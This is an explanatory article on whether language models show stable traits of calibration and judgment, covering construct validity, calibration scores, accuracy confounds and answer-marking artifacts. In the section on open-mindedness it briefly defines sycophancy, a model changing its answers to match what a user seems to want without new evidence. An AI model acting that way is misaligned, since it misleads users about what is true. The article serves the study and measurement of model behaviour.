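# Do Language Models Have Stable General Traits of Calibration and Judgment?

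## What would count as a general trait in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks count correct answers, while others measure how a model behaves when it might be wrong. Based on those scores, people call one model "well calibrated" and another "honest" or "open to correction", much as they would describe a colleague. Each of these words names a trait, which is a lasting tendency that shows in many different tasks and helps predict behaviour in new ones.

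Calibration is the clearest case. An evaluator asks the model for an answer and for its confidence in that answer, usually as a percentage but sometimes as a yes or no on whether it can answer at all. The model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A related property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. A model can easily have one property without the other. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model picked the right diagnosis in 93.5% of trials but stated a mean confidence of 78.4%, about 15 points too low. Yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones rather well, scoring 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

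A model is open-minded if it changes a stated view in proportion to the evidence offered, including evidence against that view. A sycophantic model can look much the same because it also changes its answers, but it does so to match what the user seems to want, without new evidence. A model is honest if it says what its other answers indicate it believes, whether or not that is true, and truthful if what it says is true. For example, a model that gives the same wrong date for a treaty, no matter how anyone asks, is honest but untruthful.

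If calibration is a general trait, a model that is well calibrated on trivia should also be well calibrated in fields such as law and medicine. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions from six fields and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. But the index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal as zero, so a model's score depends on how much it knows about the field as well as how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. The change of leader between fields is therefore little evidence, on its own, about calibration.

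Studies of add-on estimators, which learn to predict whether a model's answer is right, are more relevant. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained estimators on trivia and tested them on biomedical questions, where one training method lost its advantage over the others. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), an estimator moved from one clinical dataset to another still ranked cases usefully, but its confidence stayed close to the success rate of the first dataset. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that accuracy fell with smaller models and more specialised questions, while confidence ranked answers about equally well throughout. However, the comparison uses the best of several methods for each model and question set, which may make the result look better than it is.

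So a model's ranking of its answers by confidence seems to carry over between subjects better than the confidence levels themselves, and the doctor has reason to check how often the model's "90% sure" answers to medical questions are right before relying on that figure. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models monitor their own performance, treats it as unsettled whether such abilities are general or tied to the task.

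### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that calibration is a general trait may mean that models differ from one another in the same way on many tasks, that one model behaves similarly across contexts, or that a model can predict which particular questions it will get right. Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Suppose three models are overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 5, 10 and 15 points on trivia and by 25, 30 and 35 points on law. Their ranking is the same on both subjects, so a buyer could choose among them from the trivia scores alone. But each model is 20 points more overconfident on law, so a user who had learned from trivia to trust the best model's "90%" would trust it far too much on law. Conversely, if every model were overconfident by 10 points on every subject, each would be perfectly consistent, but there would be no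 differences between models to correlate.

Real models show such shifts even within one benchmark. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much four models' confidence revealed about whether their answers to trivia questions were right. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four. Gemma-2's score was more than three times as high in its best subject as in its worst (0.275 against 0.079), while the base version of Llama 3 ranged only from 0.256 to 0.331.

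Knowing which questions one will get right is a separate ability. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer individual questions from six benchmarks, one of them legal. Models that often said yes under one condition tended to do so under others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. The conditions behind that figure came from only two of the benchmarks, so four of the ten pairs compare two ways of asking about the same material. But when one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, after Moran and Whiting adjusted for overall differences in performance. On factual questions, the models appeared to share a rough sense of what is hard for language models in general. They differed mainly in their confidence threshold, which is how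 easy a question must seem before a model says it can answer it.

A general trait requires that differences between models persist from task to task. It does not require self-knowledge. A low threshold that a model shows in both mathematics and history is a trait, even if it is undesirable. Relying on a single model's "90%" also requires that the model's own level stay stable across tasks.

### From a score to a construct

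Calling a model "overconfident" because its confidence on a thousand trivia questions was eight points above its accuracy goes beyond recording what happened. It interprets the result in terms of a construct, which is a property that a test's designers want to measure but nobody can observe directly.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains what evidence such an interpretation needs, using an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. A tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly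 correlates with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition would. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence of this kind supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

Cronbach and Meehl counted construct validity as one of four kinds of validity. Messick's *Validity* (1987) treated the other three as parts of it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick wrote that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. A language model's trivia score may support the claim that the model is overconfident on short factual questions without supporting the claim that it is overconfident in general.

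On this view, there are several kinds of evidence. One is content, meaning whether the questions cover what the trait's name implies. A set made only of trivia leaves out most of what "calibration" suggests, a fault Messick called construct underrepresentation. Another is the response process, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. When Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, the models trained for step-by-step reasoning tended to work on the problem before replying. A yes from such a model reflects its skill at mathematics, but the evaluator wanted to measure how well it predicts its own success. A third is internal structure, meaning whether the parts of a test relate to each other as the theory predicts. If models that are overconfident on history are no more likely than others to be overconfident on geography, a single overall score averages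 two unrelated tendencies.

The remaining direction is how scores relate to other variables, which most arguments about model traits depend on. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree. A model that overstates its confidence on trivia should also bet too many points on its answers in a wagering test. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs do not agree merely because they share a method or reflect general ability, so a calibration score should not simply rise and fall with algebra scores. Predictive validity means that a score predicts behaviour on tasks not used to compute it, as when overconfidence on trivia predicts overconfidence on contract-law questions written after the trivia test.

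*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how badly researchers can be misled when they skip these comparisons. It reprints data that Kelley and Krey collected in 1934 on schoolchildren's character, using ratings by classmates and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same child's courtesy, but only 0.12 with the child's honesty score on the word-association test. Noise explains part of the low second figure, since the word-association measure of honesty had a reliability (the degree to which a score repeats) of only 0.38. But even with the reliabilities of the two measures, the correlation could have reached about 0.55 if both methods had measured the same thing. Most of what the classmates' honesty ratings shared with other scores came from the rating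 method.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity stated as a matter of degree, and they gave a way to bound it. If someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit on the relevant share, which therefore lies between 36% and 84%. An evaluator could apply the same method to a calibration score that correlates with knowledge.

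### When the test-taker is a language model

In the review *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027; first online June 2025) argues that a questionnaire validated on people is not automatically valid for language models. Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, and changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. Lin takes two conditions for validity from Borsboom and colleagues: the attribute must exist in the respondent, and changes in the attribute must cause changes in the score. A person who ticks "I worry about the future" has a future and can be harmed in it, whereas a model may tick it because the item, or thousands of sentences like it, appeared in its training text. Consistent scores do not establish validity either. A clinical thermometer gives the same maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water, but that reading is a poor measure of the water's temperature.

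Lin calls the proposal a dual-validity framework because it joins the question of what a score means to one from the study of experiments, namely what conclusion a design supports. With models, the same output often has to serve both purposes. In a test of open-mindedness, for example, a user might present a counterargument and the model might change its answer. The new answer is then both the measurement of open-mindedness and the supposed effect of the argument. Oh and Demberg, whose work Lin recounts, reversed many of a model's moral preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If a label can change an answer, we can't conclude from a changed answer alone that the argument caused it.

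The framework requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Using a model to sort texts may need only accuracy and reliability, while describing the model itself in psychological terms also requires evidence of construct validity. Lin does not rule out that models have traits that can be measured. Ma and colleagues built an indirect test of whether a model leans towards positive or negative language, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote.

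The argument applies less to calibration than to open-mindedness and honesty. Researchers can measure calibration without questionnaires designed for humans, by checking a model's confidence against the correct answers. The argument applies most to the other two traits when the evidence consists of a model's descriptions of itself.

### Rival explanations and the patterns they predict

A general trait is one explanation for why models that score well on one test tend to score well on another. Several more mundane explanations can account for the same tendency, and each produces a different pattern of scores across many models and tests.

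| Explanation | Correlations it predicts |
|---|---|
| A general trait | Tests of the same construct agree across scoring methods, formats, model families and settings, and still agree among models of equal ability |
| General ability | Every test correlates with ability benchmarks and often with model size; among models of equal ability the agreement shrinks towards zero |
| Shared scoring method | Tests of different constructs agree when the same formula or judge scores them; tests of one construct part ways when the scoring differs |
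| Shared question format | Agreement follows the layout, such as multiple choice or yes/no, and weakens or changes sign when the opposite reply becomes the right one |
| Common ancestry of models | The correlation is strong over the whole set of models, weak inside each family, and changes sharply when the analyst drops one family |
| Prompt or effort settings | Scores agree when two tests share a setting and diverge when they do not; one model at two settings differs from itself about as much as from other models |

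General ability deserves the most suspicion. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind a large set of leaderboard scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. Campbell and Fiske describe a cautionary case from psychology, in which three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of an ordinary mental-ability test at 0.29 to 0.48. This left nothing for social intelligence to explain. Confidence looks somewhat more promising as a trait, because models with equal knowledge can differ considerably in restraint. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, rather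 than a partial answer or an admission of ignorance.

The same rate illustrates the problem with scoring methods. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026. By the rate's definition, almost all of its responses that weren't correct were refusals or partial answers. Another test that rewards refusals would probably rank it highly too, but the agreement between the two tests wouldn't show that the model can tell what it knows. Accuracy can similarly affect calibration scores. If every model states 95% confidence on every question, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranks the models by accuracy alone.

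Researchers knew that a test's format could affect its scores long before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl cite a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the item was about. This habit interfered with measuring reasoning, but it might be what a researcher studying confidence wants to measure, provided it also appeared in tests without those answer options. Language models show a cruder format effect. Lin reports that Sühr and colleagues found models agreeing with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Two questionnaires that score agreement could therefore correlate just because models tend to agree with statements.

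Many language models share a base model or a company's training process, so they can't be counted as separate individuals the way people can. Moran and Whiting, for example, found that Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. An inherited habit can still be a real trait, but it would be a mistake to count six related models that share it as six independent pieces of evidence that it goes with some other habit. Lin warns of an extreme form of this mistake, in which researchers treat a thousand outputs from one model as a thousand participants. Related models can also differ. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a general-purpose Llama model and a related model adapted to medicine differed markedly in calibration, and the medical model was harder to trust when it was most confident.

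Settings raise the question of what "the model" refers to. Developers now let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra separately at two such effort levels, with nearly identical index scores of 44 and 43. Other settings have larger effects. Lin describes how changes to option labels, the order of definitions and other prompt details can alter a model's answers over 70% of the time. If a trait appears at one setting but not another, an evaluator should attribute it to the combination of model and setting.

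### How often benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how much of this work their designers had done. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remainder, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about how each benchmark's designers defined its subject, where they got its tasks, how they scored them and what they claimed.

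Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts with many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a difference between two models is due to chance. While 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar phenomenon, which is roughly the minimum needed to assess convergent validity.

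Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, state the limits of any reused data, guard against test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, study the errors, and argue openly for the validity of the result. For example, if a benchmark requires a strict answer format, designers can test formatting separately and allow retries, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for a lack of the ability being measured.

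The percentages are rough, because when second reviewers reread 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most of the 445 papers have little to do with traits of judgment. Reasoning was the largest group at 18.5%, and 8.1% dealt with alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as people intend. Bean and colleagues singled out alignment benchmarks for contested definitions, with "harmlessness" as their example.

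## Scoring calibration separately from knowledge

To test whether calibration is a general trait, an evaluator needs a calibration score that does not simply rise with how much a model knows. The most popular scores do not meet this requirement. The alternatives are better, but they still depend on how the evaluator obtained the model's confidence, how hard the questions were, and who or what graded the answers.

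### Obtaining a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. One prompt can request both an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, or a second prompt can show the model its own answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, but the numbers can be crude. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. The answer scale offered can also shift the figures.

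A second way is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. If the evaluator can see the probabilities the model gave to the two replies, the probability of "true" serves as a graded measure of its confidence in the answer.

Evaluators can also use the probability a model assigns to its answer instead of asking how confident it is. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, evaluators take the probability of the chosen letter, and for a longer answer they average the probabilities of its tokens. Many commercial providers withhold these probabilities. The probabilities also partly reflect how natural the wording is. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is naturally worded but false.

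The last common method is repeated sampling. The evaluator asks the same question several times, such as ten, and uses the share of answers that agree with the first one as the model's confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is scored as fully confident.

### From confidences to scores

Suppose a model answers N questions. Let cᵢ be its confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average gap is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one:

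Gap = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)

Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. The expected calibration error (ECE) limits this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. It takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances in proportion to nₖ, the number of answers in bin k:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

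The result depends on the choice of bins, and errors can still cancel inside a bin. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a family of models for European languages, reports a low ECE on the pooled test data. When the ECE was computed for each data source and then averaged, it was 0.035, more than twice as high, because the models were overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result, so lower is better:

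Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its own probability estimate. A model that guesses on four-option questions and gives 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

None of these formulas isolates discrimination. For that, evaluators use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve comes from trying every possible confidence cut-off and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it has a simple meaning:

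AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) + ½ P(the two tie)

If two models always say 90%, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are |0.85 − 0.90| = 0.05 and |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The Brier penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the first model scores 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.13 and the second 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.81 = 0.33. These scores correctly reflect that a user can rely more on the first model's "90%". But the models differ only in knowledge, since both express the same confidence in every answer and so give no hint of which answers to doubt.

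The table adds a third model, a hypothetical case from Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Its stated confidence is 95% when its answer is right and 60% when its answer is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 85% | +5 points | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Always says 90% | 60% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Says 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 80% | +8 points | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

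The third model has a worse ECE than the first, even though every mistake can be identified from its confidence. It has the best Brier score of the models because that score combines calibration with discrimination.

A real model came close to this combination of poor calibration and useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After they removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% chance. Its AUROC, however, was 0.714, and it solved four of the 17 problems to which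 it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the model's stated chances to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

Calibration is also much easier to repair. An evaluator who knows that a model's "90%" answers are right 60% of the time can relabel them as 60%, and any relabelling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) relabelled the confidences of seven models that anyone can download and run, using their answers to exam questions in 16 African languages. This cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. But if the models had to keep their error rate as low as in English by declining to give their least confident answers, they could answer only about 7.5% of the questions, the same as before relabelling.

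### Why raw calibration scores follow accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that the problem in the two-model example is general. If a model states the same confidence q on every question and has accuracy a, then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model states a confidence of q = 0.9 for every answer, each ten-point gain in accuracy lowers its Brier score by 0.08, even though the way it expresses confidence hasn't changed. Higher accuracy also lowers the score when confidence varies between answers, as long as the model's confidence in right answers is closer to 1 than its confidence in wrong answers is to 0.

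They then compared eight pairs of open models on five question sets. Some pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning before it answered. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's, and lower is better (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). We can't tell from this correlation alone whether accurate models express confidence better or only get the mechanical bonus, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three different controls for accuracy.

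One way, instance alignment, keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which was a median of 78% of the questions. Distribution alignment keeps every question but weights them so that the two models have equal accuracy. In the two-model example, each of the more accurate model's right answers would count 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 times and each wrong one 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 times. Its ECE would become 0.30 and its Brier score 0.33, the same as the other model's. Candidate alignment changes the task by pooling both models' answers and having each model state its confidence in every answer.

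On trivia, for example, Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter version was right 71.7% of the time and the 7-billion version 41.4%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) When the models stated their confidence, the large one had the better raw ECE, 0.206 against 0.328. After distribution alignment, the large model's ECE was worse, 0.400 against 0.328. The two were nearly equal after instance alignment, and the large model did better again after candidate alignment. When confidence came from repeated sampling instead, the small model had the better raw ECE, 0.089 against 0.117.

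The controlled comparison reversed the raw ranking in 265 of 720 cases, which cover every combination of model pair, question set, confidence method, control and score. Some of those reversals involve models that were nearly tied, so chance could have produced them. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions at random 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. On ECE alone, 71.7% of the 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method showed a reversal under at least one of the three controls. Reversals were notably more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten points.

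But a reversal doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong. Suppose one model always gives 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Another always gives 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. If we reweight the first model's answers until only 60% are right, its ECE rises to 0.25 and it ranks below the second. This adjustment assumes that the first model would still give 85% confidence on harder questions, which is what an evaluator would want to test. The reversals are therefore strong evidence that raw scores can't rank models of unequal ability, but weaker evidence about which model is better calibrated. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default, with instance alignment as a check. They tested no closed commercial models.

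*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead includes accuracy as a variable in a regression. Higher accuracy was associated with lower ECE and Brier scores, but differences between languages remained after adjusting for accuracy. Knowledge seems to explain much, but not all, of what calibration scores measure.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, offer a simpler kind of evidence. They gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That contrast is thin, because its Brier score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The human volunteer who took the same test makes the point better. That person was right 70.5% of the time against Gemini's 82.7%, and still had a Brier score of 0.105.

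### Discrimination depends on the task as well

AUROC avoids the reweighting problem because giving extra weight to all wrong answers does not change how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy fell to the level in the African languages, the gap in AUROC did not change. But AUROC does depend on which questions are in the test. The models scored 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions. Much of a high AUROC comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which models have little chance to do when all the questions are hard.

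The measured gap therefore depends on how an evaluator matches the questions. Grimbly found that it almost vanished when the English set included just enough hard questions to bring accuracy down to the level in the African languages. When the comparison instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. Even then, the models knew less in the African languages, and Grimbly concludes that the data can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions.

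Higher accuracy does not guarantee a higher AUROC, either. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-4.1 mini diagnosed more cases correctly than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC, 0.786 against 0.873. Each model answered only 108 cases, so those figures depend on a handful of errors. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it could not be calculated for one model that made no errors.

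Psychologists met this problem long ago and dealt with it using signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Suppose a model must label sentences as positive or negative. Its hit rate is the share of positive sentences it labels positive, and its false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it labels positive. Its sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

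where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give roughly 1 − (−1) = 2. The measure meta-d′ then works backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings the model gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the information that went into the answers and less than 1 if some of it got lost.

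*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination of model and task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not differ significantly, so the apparent differences in self-knowledge were probably differences in task difficulty. Mistral's M-ratio did vary between tasks. In one comparison between different models on different tasks, DeepSeek had the higher AUROC but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

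Meta-d′ does not suit most of the questions people ask language models. "What is the capital of Australia?" has no second stimulus to confuse with the first, so there is no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. An evaluator can apply the method anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio (the M-ratio) is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the study and dropped it for this reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) takes a simpler approach and computes a d′ directly from a model's judgements of whether it knows the answer. This measures discrimination but does not correct for task difficulty.

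### Measuring confidence as information

For open-ended questions, Cacioli's July 2026 version uses a measure that needs no two-way choice:

Information score = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, which measures our uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. It is one bit for a model that is right half the time and zero for one that is always right. I is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Gemma 2, for example, answered 62.7% of trivia questions correctly, so its H was about 0.95 bits, and seeing its confidence reduced that by 15%.

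Cacioli tested four open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-trained versions, Mistral with 7 billion, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Each answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and sorted it into eight bins. Because even random data can seem to carry a little information, Cacioli shuffled the confidences 2,000 times and subtracted the score that the shuffled data produced.

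On trivia, the information score ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 to 0.300 for the Llama base model, nearly twice as high. The Llama base model also gained more from answering only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Its accuracy rose by 26.3 points, compared with 17.4 for Gemma 2. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed the information score for three of the four.

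Pop culture was the best subject for three of the models, and sport was the best for the instruction-trained Llama model, whose scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.350. The models' ranking changed much less between subjects than their scores did, which is what a general trait would produce. Gemma 2 came last in all six subjects, and the two Llama models took the top two places in five of them.

The pattern weakens outside TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the Llama models led again, but Mistral came last, at 0.085 against Gemma 2's 0.108. Both leaders are versions of the same model, so their lead might come from their shared origin. The correlation between the information score and accuracy was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, so neither figure is strong evidence about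 whether knowledge and self-knowledge are related.

Cacioli also tested only compressed versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only short factual questions, so the results are limited evidence about language models in general. The method can't be used on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

### How a scorer can create a trait

The earlier version of Cacioli's study had a more striking result, in which the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. Mistral was the least accurate and Gemma 2 the most. This pattern turned out to be largely an artifact of the program that marked the answers.

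That program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed correct form exactly or almost exactly. It would accept "Canberra" but reject a full sentence naming Canberra as the capital. A check against 1,200 human judgements showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models are much wordier than others. Cacioli then changed the program to accept any answer that contained a correct form, and recomputed all the results.

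| Model | Trivia accuracy, old marking | Trivia accuracy, corrected | Information score, old marking | Information score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

With the corrected marking, Mistral fell from first place to third, and the others hardly moved. A second test would not have exposed the mistake, because the same faulty program marked both tests and made Mistral's confidence look unusually informative on each. On Natural Questions, Mistral came first under the old marking, with 0.243, and last under the corrected marking.

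Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain how this can happen. They prove that marking errors unrelated to confidence only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. Errors related to confidence bias the result in one direction. Answer length is an obvious source of such bias. The total probability of an answer falls with each added word, so long answers look uncertain. If the marking program also wrongly fails long answers, low confidence will seem to predict mistakes. In tests with seven ways of marking, answer length alone did about as well as real confidence measures when the marking relied on word overlap, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. Cacioli's measure averages over tokens, which removes the most direct effect of length, so it is less clear exactly how wordiness raised Mistral's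 score.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to judge answers, after checking it against human markers. Cacioli only partly fixed the scoring program. In a further sample covering seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program still rejected were right, and that share varied 2.4-fold between models, so small differences in the ranking may change again.

### What to report for each model

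An evaluator should report at least three numbers for each model, each with a confidence interval. The first is accuracy, which measures how much the model knows about the subject. The second is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which shows whether the model is over- or underconfident. ECE and the Brier score don't show this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident on two. The third is discrimination, which can be measured by AUROC or, on two-choice tasks, by the M-ratio as well. ECE and the Brier score are useful additions only when the models being compared have similar accuracy, or when they are reported alongside a comparison that controls for accuracy.

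The intervals matter most for discrimination, because the precision of its estimate depends mostly on the number of correct or incorrect answers, whichever is smaller. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved 10.3% of its conjectures (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%), so it was clearly overconfident, by 51 points. Its AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.52 to 0.91, or from nearly useless to excellent. Even that interval is too narrow, because several of the solved problems shared a proof strategy.

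Evaluators usually get an interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test questions at random many times and recalculating the score each time. Grimbly kept all the translations and answer orders of a question together when redrawing, because treating them as separate questions would make the results look more certain than they are. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same redrawn questions for both, as Yang and colleagues did. ECE needs more care because of its bins, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version based on squared errors. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in marking, so the evaluator also needs to have people check a sample of each model's answers and to publish the marking error rate for each model.

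## Checking that a score repeats across wordings, sessions and self-reports

Resampling a test's questions at random shows how much a score depends on those particular questions, but not whether it would stay about the same with a different answer scale, a reworded prompt or a new conversation. A score's reliability is how well it repeats on the same model or with equivalent questions. Evaluators need to know it before they look for a trait, because noise can make two tests of the same trait look almost unrelated.

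### How noise hides a correlation

Suppose each model's observed score is its true score plus random error. Then

Reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation between models' scores is noise. Noise in either of two tests weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as attenuation:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

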